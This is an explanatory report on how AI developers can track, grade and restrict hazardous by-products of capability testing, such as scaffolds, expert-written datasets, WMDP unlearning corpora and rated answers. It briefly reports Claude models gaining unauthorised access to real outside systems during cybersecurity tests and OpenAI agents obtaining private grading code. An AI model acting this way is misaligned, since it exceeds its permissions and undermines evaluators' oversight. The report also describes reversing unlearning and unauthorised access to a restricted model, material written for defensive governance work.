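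For network attacks, the best evidence is Anthropic's follow-up to the Incalmo experiment. On a simulated network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax, Claude Sonnet 3.5 stopped before finding the targets when it ran without Incalmo. The later Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts with only standard tools, so it could do some of what the earlier model had needed the scaffold for. But Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks without Incalmo. The strongest models of late 2026 probably need it less, but a custodian would have to test them to know.

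### The removal test

A custodian can estimate how much of a scaffold's performance comes from specialist knowledge by taking that knowledge out:

1. Run the complete scaffold on tasks that its authors didn't use while writing it.
2. Remove the task-specific prompts, stored solutions and specialist programs. Put general substitutes in their place so that the software still runs.
3. Run the reduced scaffold on the same tasks, with the same model, time limit and number of attempts.

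In the calendar example, a note that date errors often involve leap years would be removed, and the tools for opening files and running tests would stay. If a hacking scaffold solves 60 of 100 tasks when complete and 25 after the removal, the removed material accounts for the other 35 and is the hazardous part. If the reduced version still solves 57, the scaffold is mostly general software and probably adds little to what public scaffolds already offer. The simple scaffolds from the gpt-oss tests would probably show a similarly small drop.

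Testers need to remove the specialist parts together as well as one at a time, because a part can wrongly seem unimportant when it is the only one removed. Incalmo had a separate program for each of five kinds of step. When Singer and colleagues had Sonnet 3.5 do the work of just one program, it could still succeed on all three test networks, depending on which program they replaced, but when it did the work of all five, it succeeded on none.

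Somebody also has to read the removed files, because the change in score doesn't measure how dangerous they are. Stored answers to public puzzles can raise a score substantially without being dangerous. But a strong model may not need expert instructions that would teach a person a lot, so removing them might barely change the score.

The result also depends on the model. A thief may have to use a weaker open-weight model because the best models refuse, and a weaker model may depend more on the specialist parts. The test should therefore include both the evaluator's own model and the best open-weight model available, and the custodian should repeat it when a much better open-weight model comes out.

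## Tracing the copies: contractors, evaluators and later training runs

Even when a custodian knows how dangerous a dataset or scaffold is, they still have to find every copy. OpenAI appears as a holder in most rows of the gpt-oss inventory, but a company that size has many teams and storage systems, and outside specialists wrote some of the data. People make most copies for ordinary reasons, such as asking a colleague to check an answer, and rarely record them.

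### One dataset and its copies

Suppose a microbiologist joins a contractor platform, a company that recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers. Over two months she writes 300 answers about failed cell cultures, explaining what probably went wrong and what she would check first. Much of this comes from her own experience and isn't in any textbook.

The contractor's drafts are on her laptop, which backs up to a cloud service every night. Her contract may require her to delete them when the project ends, but nobody can easily check, and she may not think to delete the backup. She will also remember much of what she wrote.

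The platform keeps the finished answers, the earlier versions and the reviewers' comments in case the contractor disputes her pay or the client complains about quality. It may also have screenshots of her computer. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary of lawsuits against one such platform, mentions software that captured screenshots of contractors' computers. A screenshot of a half-written answer is another copy, and a search for the dataset's file name won't find it.

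The developer receives the answers and converts them into its training format. An engineer copies the converted data to the training machines, and two researchers keep copies in their own folders so they can run experiments and later repeat or explain the results. When one of the researchers moves to another team, his folder may remain with nobody responsible for it.

An outside grader then gets some of the questions and the model's answers, much as METR received transcripts for its review of the gpt-oss tests. A grader that publishes a conclusion has a good reason to keep the transcripts that support it. The transcripts may also contain whole passages written by the microbiologist, because a model trained on her answers will sometimes repeat them.

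The developer's backup system has also been copying all these folders. Companies often make backups hard to alter so that an intruder or a careless employee can't destroy them. This also makes it hard to delete a single file, so the company may wait for the whole backup to expire. If somebody restores a damaged server from it before then, a deleted dataset may come back.

Two years later, another team is collecting data for a general science model. It finds the 300 answers in a shared catalogue under a name like "bio_qa_v3", with no record of who wrote them or why, and adds them to its training data. The new model's weights then hold some of the content too.

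By now there are about a dozen copies, and the developer's list may show one or two. At a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a 40-megabyte dataset costs less than a tenth of a cent a month. Deleting it takes somebody's time and may turn out to be a mistake.

Old records can also be valuable for safety, because a company can't review transcripts it has deleted. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed its transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* encourages other developers to review their own transcripts.

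### Open documents at Scale AI

Scale AI is an American company that hires contractors to write and label training data. In June 2025, Business Insider found that it was running projects for major clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, some of which they could also edit. The reporters reviewed thousands of pages in 85 documents, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025).

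At least seven of the documents were confidential Google manuals on how contractors should deal with particular weaknesses in Bard, the company's chatbot. The xAI material covered at least ten projects and included 700 prompts for improving a chatbot's conversation. The Meta material included labelled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak.

Other open spreadsheets listed contractors' private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". In a biology project, a list like that could be hazardous even without the data, because a stranger could use it to identify and contact the experts who had written the best answers.

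Scale AI told Business Insider that it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems. The restriction would prevent new leaks of the same kind but couldn't retrieve anything people had already downloaded.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to make training data, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Hackers breached it in March 2026 through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that a group known as TeamPCP first attacked a security scanner called Trivy and obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login details. On March 27 the group used them to publish two malicious versions of the library, which collected passwords and access keys from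 the computers that installed them.

The malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, but Mercor told its staff that the attack had affected thousands of organisations. A client that carefully checked Mercor's own security could still have missed the danger, because the weak point was a tool that neither company had written.

The stolen data reportedly came to about four terabytes. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, lists 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. The files may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. A seller using the name of a well-known hacking group, Lapsus$, offered the data online. Wired's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) reports that security researchers doubted the seller was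 connected to the original group.

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely. Contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours, and Mercor didn't tell them exactly why. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. The commercial damage to Mercor seems to have been limited. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a client because of the breach, but by July it was discussing an investment that would value it at $20 billion, twice its valuation in October.

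None of these reports on Scale AI or Mercor mentions hazardous elicitation data among the exposed files. The two cases show one way such data could leak, but they are not evidence that it has leaked or caused harm.

They don't rule it out either. Companies like Mercor are secretive about their work and use codenames for projects, so an outsider reading a list of stolen files might not recognise a biology dataset. A 40-megabyte dataset would also be only a hundred-thousandth of the claimed four terabytes. Wired also reported that it was unclear whether the exposed data would meaningfully help even a competing AI developer.

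### From a leaked naming format to Claude Mythos Preview

Leaked details can be useful even if the data itself is harmless. On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, members of a private Discord channel who collect information about unreleased models gained access to the model despite its restrictions.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, Bloomberg's source said the Mercor breach had revealed details of this format. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which also relies on Bloomberg, reports that the knowledge came from hackers who had obtained it from Mercor.

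The connection to Mercor therefore rests on one news report and an unnamed source. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* retells the Bloomberg story without mentioning Mercor. Even if the source was right, the leaked format only partly explains how the group got in, because somebody with a contractor's access also helped them. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used this person's login details.

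The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly used the model for harmless tasks rather than attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond one contractor's environment.

A hazard inventory would normally leave out a naming format. Nobody could use it to build a weapon, and Anthropic's contractors presumably needed to know it. But when a developer sends data to an outside company, internal project names, folder paths and web addresses go with it unless somebody removes them. These details may later help a stranger find something much more dangerous than the file they came from.

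The case also shows that a single entry in the "known holders" column can represent many people. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident "was bound to happen" and that thousands of people probably had access to the model across the organisations Anthropic had approved.

### How WMDP spread

Copies of WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge that OpenAI used in training gpt-oss, are easier to follow because many researchers have published what they did with it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers use it for "unlearning", a kind of fine-tuning meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact.

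The team included people from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and the training-data supplier Scale AI, so such suppliers do sometimes work on hazardous subjects. The specialists wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an early step towards it or one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Two more judged whether each biology or chemistry question was too sensitive to publish, and lawyers checked the whole set against American export rules.

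The team held back 122 biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a fair substitute for the more hazardous ones. The benchmark has 4,157 public questions in an early version of the paper and 3,668 in the published version, so anyone tracing it has to look for two sets of different sizes.

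Unlearning also uses a forget corpus, which is a collection of documents about what the model should lose, and a retain corpus, which covers what it should keep. WMDP's biology forget corpus consists of published papers that the question writers had used. People who want it fill in a form from SecureBio, list every collaborator who might see it, and agree not to pass it on without permission. Since the papers are already public, the restriction mainly protects the list of which ones were chosen, as with the withheld reading list from the Nth Country Experiment.

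The terms for the cybersecurity texts are less clear. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a later unlearning method, describes both the biology and cybersecurity forget texts as release-controlled. For chemistry, *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) found no public forget corpus. Li and colleagues had not tried unlearning in chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the loss of useful knowledge.

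| Part of WMDP | Who could get it |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions with answers | Anyone |
| 122 sensitive biology questions | Held back by the team |
| Biology forget corpus | People who accept SecureBio's terms |
| Cybersecurity forget corpus | Release-controlled, according to *SHRED*; exact terms unclear |
| Biology and cybersecurity retain corpora | Anyone |
| Chemistry forget corpus | No public version in 2024 |

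One copy of the page for CAIS's *WMDP Benchmark* on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, listed about 25,700 downloads of the questions and 565 of the biology forget corpus. Fewer people than that may have copies, because one researcher's software may download the same file many times. But even a few hundred independent holders would be too many for anybody to contact and check.

### Using the same text to remove knowledge or teach it

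A forget corpus has to cover the hazardous subject because the unlearning method uses it to identify what to remove. Somebody could therefore use the same corpus to teach a model the subject by changing only the training method.

In their first tests, Li and colleagues worked with Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, and reduced its score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. Guessing would score 25%. They then tried to reverse the process in a related model by fine-tuning it on their cybersecurity text, and its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered.

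It isn't clear whether they used the retain corpus, as in the description of the experiment, or the forget corpus, as in the caption of the results figure. If they used the forget corpus, the experiment is a direct example of how material for removing knowledge can restore it. The result would be more worrying if they used the retain corpus, which covers ordinary topics such as databases and operating systems, because harmless text would have been enough to bring the knowledge back.

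Later projects made new versions of the material. Li and colleagues had designed their unlearning method to work without the test questions, but *EvoMU* (2026) uses the biology questions themselves as training examples for unlearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) used one of Google's Gemini models to write new questions and answers from the biology and cybersecurity corpora. A promise not to distribute the original corpus doesn't obviously cover questions that a model has written from it.

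*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) replaces the experts' forget corpus with textbook-style material written by a model. The results were promising, which weakens the case for restricting the original, because a researcher or an attacker may be able to generate a substitute. But the substitute is also a new file about a hazardous subject, and the experts who screened WMDP did not review it.

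Deleting a corpus wouldn't remove all the knowledge that WMDP tests. *SHRED* searched the forget corpora for long words from each correct answer and found at least one match for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches were coincidences, and a substantial fraction of the questions depended on knowledge from outside the corpora.

OpenAI completed the reversal when it trained gpt-oss on WMDP questions. This was hardly misuse, since OpenAI was testing for danger and the questions had been carefully screened. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) shows that researchers are still using the benchmark two and a half years after its release. Each project may leave behind another modified copy.

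### Safety classifiers

Building safety classifiers also gives developers a good reason to reuse hazardous data. These programs sort text into categories, such as "hazardous biology" and "ordinary biology", and developers can use them to block dangerous answers or to remove documents before training a model.

A classifier that blocks dangerous answers usually needs labelled examples of both dangerous and harmless ones. The by-products of an elicitation are well suited to this. A dangerous answer that an expert has rated 9 out of 10 is a clear example of what to block, and a harmless answer on a similar topic teaches the classifier not to block too much. The safety team may therefore ask to keep the same files that the security team wants to delete.

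Classifiers also outlast the models they were built for. Wallace and colleagues mention that OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's original training data with classifiers from GPT-4o, an earlier model, but they don't say which examples those classifiers were trained on. A developer may need the original examples to correct or update an old classifier, which is another reason to keep the data through several generations of models.

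One compromise is to delete the examples and keep the classifier trained on them. This reduces the risk, but an attacker could still run a good classifier on a large collection of text and keep whatever it flags. Li and colleagues did something similar for a legitimate purpose when they had a language model rate GitHub passages for how much they would help an attacker, and put only those rated 9 or 10 into the forget corpus. A custodian should therefore list a classifier as a by-product of its training data and consider what somebody could find with it.

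### How tests get into training data

Some reuse is accidental. Developers collect much of their training text with programs that copy public web pages. If a researcher prints ten test questions in a paper's appendix, or a student uploads a whole benchmark along with some code, the next collection may include that material.

Test material can also come from a developer's own records. Running a test through a chatbot produces conversations that look much like any others, and the company may store them with the rest. A team that later gathers old conversations for training may not notice that some contain questions from a private test. The same could happen at an outside company that provides the computers or software for the test.

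The usual worry is that the next model will have seen the answers, so a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is safer than underestimating the danger. But the developer may impose unnecessary safeguards, and will find it harder to notice a real improvement.

A second worry with hazardous material is that the model may learn the contents. It probably learns little from one accidental copy in a very large collection, but it is more likely to learn from a question that appears on hundreds of pages with its answer and a discussion.

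### What canary strings can and can't do

A canary string is a marker that an evaluator puts into a test. It might be 32 random characters long, with 16 possible digits and letters for each character. That allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, so the same string will practically never appear elsewhere by chance. Before training a model, a developer can search the training data for the string and discard every document that contains it.

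Testers can also use the string afterwards to check whether it was in a model's training data. If the model can produce the second half when given the first, it has almost certainly seen a document containing the string. That document may have been the test itself or a web page that discusses the string. Failure to complete the string is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because models don't memorise all their training data.

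A canary string works only if the developer knows about it, searches for it and is willing to discard the matches. It offers no protection against a developer that trains on a test deliberately, as OpenAI did with published benchmarks for gpt-oss. A thief can also type the string into a search engine to look for forgotten copies.

Ordinary reformatting is probably the most common way to lose the string. The EvoMU researchers converted each WMDP question into a prompt containing the question and its answer options. If a test has the string only at the top of the original file, that kind of conversion leaves it behind. Putting the string in every record helps, but somebody may still copy only the columns they need. The string is also unlikely to survive if someone translates the questions or a model writes new ones from them. A screenshot may contain the string, but a text search won't find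 it there.

Developers can partly make up for this by searching for distinctive phrases from the test as well as the string. This catches many copies that lack the string, but not thorough paraphrases. The developer also needs to have the test, or at least some of its wording, which creates another copy.

Evaluators can also put a different string in each recipient's copy. If a leaked file still has its string, the owner can tell whose copy it came from. The string can't show whether the recipient published the file, lost it in a break-in like Mercor's or passed it to a colleague who did.

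Besides people and automatic collection programs, the tested model itself can seek out and copy test material. In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, five of OpenAI's agents obtained private grading code from the company's own research computers, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). An investigator tracing copies therefore has to check the model's transcripts and every place where it could have saved a file.

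## Setting hazard levels and deciding who may see what

Before paying an expert to write out a dangerous procedure, an evaluator should find out whether the test needs one, because a file that doesn't exist can't leak and has no copies to trace. If the test does need one, somebody has to decide how hazardous the procedure is and who may read it. Two published grading schemes can help, although neither was designed for material left over from testing AI models.

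### Whether the test needs the hazardous item

Most tests use a safer substitute for the real task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that testers cannot observe whether an amateur builds a bioweapon with a model's help. They can instead check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on the subject. They can lower the hazard further by using a placeholder, a partial answer or a less dangerous stand-in, but each makes the test less accurate.

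A placeholder is a blank where the dangerous detail would go, like the missing bacterium names in one version of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. Prompts with placeholders test whether a model knows the general method. But two organisms may need quite different handling, and a model that knows one well may know little about the other. A blank may also affect whether the model refuses, so the refusal rate doesn't reliably predict how it would respond to a real request.

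A test can also ask for a partial answer, such as one step of a procedure. Errors add up over a long task, so testing steps separately can make a model look more useful to an attacker than it is. It also can't show whether the model would leave steps out, which was more common than outright error in the bacterial benchmark's pilot.

The loss of accuracy is harder to estimate when a test uses a stand-in, such as a harmless organism. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to measure it. Researchers would calculate how similar various tasks are, then check whether scores on the stand-in predict scores on similar tasks that are also safe to run. The suggested pass mark is an R² above 0.25, where R² is the share of the variation in scores that the prediction accounts for, so a stand-in could pass with almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Because nobody would run the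 dangerous task itself, researchers would still have to judge whether the stand-in predicts scores on that task too.

Some stand-in tasks differ from the real task in obvious ways. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025, for the research group Epoch AI) discusses ProtocolQA, a test in which models look for errors that its creators inserted into public protocols. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

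Stand-in tests give better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives an invented example of a multiple-choice test on which novices score 60%. Answering the questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability, but a higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it.

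Easy, less hazardous stand-in tests worked well while models were weak. The best models now beat experts on many biology tests, so an easy test can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. A more realistic and more hazardous test might settle the question, but it is worth running only if the result could change a decision. OpenAI already treats GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution. Another test to confirm that rating would create a hazardous file without changing any decision, though a test of whether the model had reached Critical might be worth the risk.

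An evaluator who chooses a stand-in should record why it is good enough. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) expect such a justification from developers who test their safeguards on less hazardous requests. A developer might show that it trained the model to refuse those requests as thoroughly as the real ones.

### A nuclear classifier built without nuclear secrets

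Sometimes the hazardous material already exists, but its owner can't share it. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that flags conversations in which somebody may be trying to develop nuclear weapons. It had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the US nuclear arsenal. The NNSA couldn't share classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

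Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, written so that they could legally share it. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and generated test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, numbering more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's results on the prompts, Anthropic made changes, and the two repeated the process.

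In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying, so a set of 300 would have had only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a hundred would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80.

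Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic first ran the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic. There it raised false alarms over conversations about events in the Middle East, but a second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

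Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear* summarises her argument that Anthropic's classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. However, the physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment designed a nuclear weapon without access to secrets, and a model trained on the open literature might help somebody else do the same.

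A less visible weakness of the arrangement is that Anthropic could not have deliberately written test prompts about subjects too secret for the NNSA to hint at, so the 94.8% would not reflect them. Even so, the approach could work in biology. Specialists who hold hazardous data could supply general warning signs and check the results without the developer ever needing the data.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

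When a test does need hazardous material, the developer has to decide how much to reveal about it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) reflects discussions among the leading AI developers that belong to this industry body. It covers information from biology tests and recommends that developers share something more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create an information or attention hazard. An asterisk below marks anything that may change tier depending on the test's results.

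| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; field of biology; outline of the method; profile of any human participants; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; full methods and results for public benchmarks; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis of results\*; high-level model enhancements\* |
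| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model\*; training data; private datasets |

A threat model here describes who might attack, by what route and with what help from AI. Model enhancements are methods that raise a model's performance, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, so they include most of what elicitation involves.

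The experts disagreed about whether developers should publish the enhancements. Many wanted them to, because a test score means little to readers who don't know how hard the testers tried. Others worried that publication would draw attention to dangerous capabilities and help people misuse models. There wasn't enough agreement to put enhancements in Tier 1, so they went into Tier 2. A footnote suggests that developers could still publish how many hours they spent or a general principle such as using tools. The brief isn't quite consistent here, since its table puts even "high-level" enhancements in Tier 2.

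Training data and private datasets have no asterisk, so they stay in Tier 3 whatever the test finds. The reasons include commercial secrecy as well as misuse. The one exception is for datasets used only in testing, which evaluators may sometimes share within a trusted network. OpenAI, a Forum member, named several public tests it had used as training data in its gpt-oss paper. On a strict reading, those names belonged in Tier 3, but publishing them probably did little harm because the tests were already public.

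The asterisks matter most when a model turns out to be dangerous. If it has crossed a capability threshold, its developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some of the experts wanted more openness than usual when a developer argues that its model lacks an ability, because outsiders need to check the argument and there is less to hide. A developer that follows both suggestions will publish the most about the models it is least worried about. Readers could then learn something from a vague report if the developer's earlier ones were detailed.

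### Biosecurity Data Levels

The Frontier Model Forum assigns tiers mostly by type of information. Bloomfield and colleagues' Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) instead grade pathogen data by what an AI model could learn from it. BDLs are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What a model could learn | Typical data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Most biological data | Open; monitoring optional |
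| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Genetic sequences and protein structures | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Sequences labelled with their effects; laboratory measurements | Accredited users |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that are likely to infect humans more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat | The same kinds of data for human viruses; animal studies | Approval of the intended use |
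| BDL-4 | How to make likely pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Measurements from variants with enhanced properties | Screening beforehand |

Technical controls start with access logs and become stricter with each level. Hazard rises most steeply when the data links a virus's genes to what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such links are hard to work out from sequences alone, but acknowledge that some models already predict a virus's fitness that way and that the levels would need revising if this became common.

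Under the proposal, the lead scientist would grade the data before collecting it, and a local committee would review the grade within a guaranteed time. A new federal Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and handle the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as to researchers with government grants.

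The guaranteed time limit and the right of appeal respond to problems at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide and scientists have complained that some of the decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that neither opponents of the research nor its funders should make the decisions. In most elicitations, the company that paid for the data also grades it, so somebody outside the team should at least review the grade.

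### What must change for elicitation by-products

Bloomfield and colleagues designed the levels for new data about pathogens, mainly with biological models in mind. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the paper, has said that the concern isn't off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. By-products of elicitation come largely from testing models like these, so the scheme needs several changes.

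The levels above BDL-0 cover only viruses, so a list of nerve agents, a working exploit and a correct answer about a dangerous bacterium would all be BDL-0, with no restrictions. The higher levels need equivalents for bacteria, chemistry and cyberattacks.

The levels also don't account for what people could learn from reading a by-product. A novice may get little from a table of laboratory measurements but could find a clearly written procedure useful without any model's help. A by-product's level should reflect whichever is more dangerous, what a model could learn from it or what a person could.

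Another change is to date each grade, because marginal risk shifts as public models improve. The pathogen proposal covers only newly created data, but a developer may have years of old transcripts that nobody has graded.

Grading files one by one can also miss a hazard. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity* describes Holko's argument that risk now lies in how components combine, so every step can comply with the rules while the whole is unsafe. For example, the answers from the bacterial benchmark's pilot and the spreadsheet of ratings might each get a low hazard level but be more hazardous together. A custodian should grade two such files together unless different people hold them and nobody can easily get both.

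Software needs its own hazard grade. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 report by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for the nonprofit NTI, which proposed that access to biological AI tools should depend on each tool's risk. A custodian could likewise grade each scaffold by what it lets a model do that a public scaffold doesn't.

With these changes, the five levels might read as follows:

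- Level 0 adds nothing significant to public models and sources.
- Level 1 teaches general skills in a field close to a hazardous one.
- Level 2 gives practical help with a harm of limited scale.
- Level 3 gives practical help with a known way of causing mass harm.
- Level 4 helps somebody do worse than the known methods allow.

This keeps the original progression, in which the damage grows with each level and Level 4 covers dangers that don't yet exist. The boundaries are still vague, and two reviewers could easily disagree about what counts as "practical help". Having them grade the same 20 items separately would show how much they disagree.

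### Four items graded

Suppose an evaluator tests a model's knowledge of a bacterium that could cause mass harm, and the test leaves four items:

- a sample question for the public report, with the organism and the important steps blacked out
- an unpublished procedure that an expert wrote as training data
- 500 of the model's answers, each with experts' scores for accuracy and danger
- a scaffold that lets the model open files, run programs and search the web, with no specialist content

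| Item | Frontier Model Forum tier | BDL as written | Adapted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted sample question | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert-written procedure | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rated answers | Not named, but probably 3; average scores 1 | 0 | 3 if the best answers would really help |
| General-purpose scaffold | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The original data levels would leave all four items unrestricted. Changing the bacterium to a virus wouldn't necessarily raise the procedure's level, because the procedure teaches laboratory skill rather than the properties of a virus. Its level would rise only if it included data such as measurements of how particular mutations affect transmission.

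The schemes give the same result for the sample question, provided the redaction works. But a specialist may be able to guess a missing name from the temperature, timing or equipment. Before publishing the question, the evaluator can ask an expert and a strong model to fill in the blanks. If either succeeds, the evaluator should redact more or choose another question.

The procedure is in Tier 3 because it is training data, and it would be even if it described how to grow yoghurt cultures. The adapted levels depend on a file's contents, so the yoghurt version would be Level 0. This difference is important for a custodian with thousands of files, because if everything is in the top tier, people get used to working around the restrictions and the few dangerous files get no special care.

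No tier mentions rated answers. The average scores are a main finding, which the developer can normally publish. The answers and their individual scores most resemble a private dataset, and they might also reveal a specific weakness in the model. The Frontier Model Forum would limit private datasets to people for whom the information is "decision relevant", and that principle can settle most requests. The manager who decides whether to release the model needs the averages and perhaps a few summaries. The team training a safety classifier needs the answers and a label for how dangerous each one is, but it doesn't need the accuracy scores, which a thief could use to pick out the reliable answers.

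The tiers and the adapted levels differ most clearly on the scaffold. It counts as a model enhancement, so its details belong in Tier 2, but its adapted level is 0 because anyone can download something similar. The removal test can show whether a particular scaffold is that ordinary. A hacking scaffold full of expert knowledge could end up at Level 3, which would be stricter than Tier 2.

When the schemes disagree, applying the stricter grade is a safe temporary choice, but it shouldn't become permanent just because nobody looked into why they disagree. The inventory should record both grades, the date, who decided and why. It should also distinguish danger from commercial secrecy, since a company may have good business reasons to hide a harmless file.

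### What outsiders can't check

Restricting access to material, even when it is dangerous, prevents outsiders from checking the results. Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests by June 2025. Four of them, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had apparently published nothing. The others had described some of their tests so briefly that Ho and Berg could do "little more than take what the labs say on trust".

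One of their examples is Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic would have seen a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. That would be a score of 125%, which is impossible unless the scale went above 100%. It may have, but Anthropic's report on the model didn't state the maximum score, although doing so would hardly have helped anyone plan an attack.

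Trust is a problem because developers have a financial interest in the result, since a finding of danger can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues point to earlier cases in which companies misled the public about safety, including Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck's concealment of worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes a related problem, that outsiders can't easily judge what a biological model might be able to do when its training data is inaccessible.

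Some checks would require publishing the material that makes a test dangerous. To confirm that experts graded 500 answers correctly, a reader would need the answers, which can't be withdrawn once published. Ho and Berg accept that this justifies some secrecy, but they doubt that it explains all the missing details. The omission of the maximum score supports their doubt.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM tries to separate the details that outsiders need from those that are dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and arrived at 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and none for the rest.

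Many of the criteria require the developer to report facts that would be of little use to an attacker, such as the number of questions, how often the graders agreed, which safeguards were active and how long the developer had to interpret the results before release. The developer must also print a sample question and answer for each test, but may black out much of both. In one invented example, McCaslin and colleagues hide the organism and the laboratory steps but give the approximate length of the hidden text. They also state that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty, which shows readers how demanding the test is while revealing very little about how to pass it.

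If a detail is too dangerous to print, the developer can show it to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The report then loses no points for omitting the detail. STREAM allows more to be published than the Frontier Model Forum's tiers do, since it calls for a reasonably full description of how the testers elicited the model's best performance. The Forum's experts couldn't agree about similar information.

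The STREAM standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a high score isn't evidence that a model is safe or that the test was any good. A statement from a checker is only as reliable as the checker's access and independence. OpenAI, for example, had METR cut a comparison from its account of the gpt-oss tests. Readers need to know what the checker saw, who paid for the work and whether the developer could change the statement.

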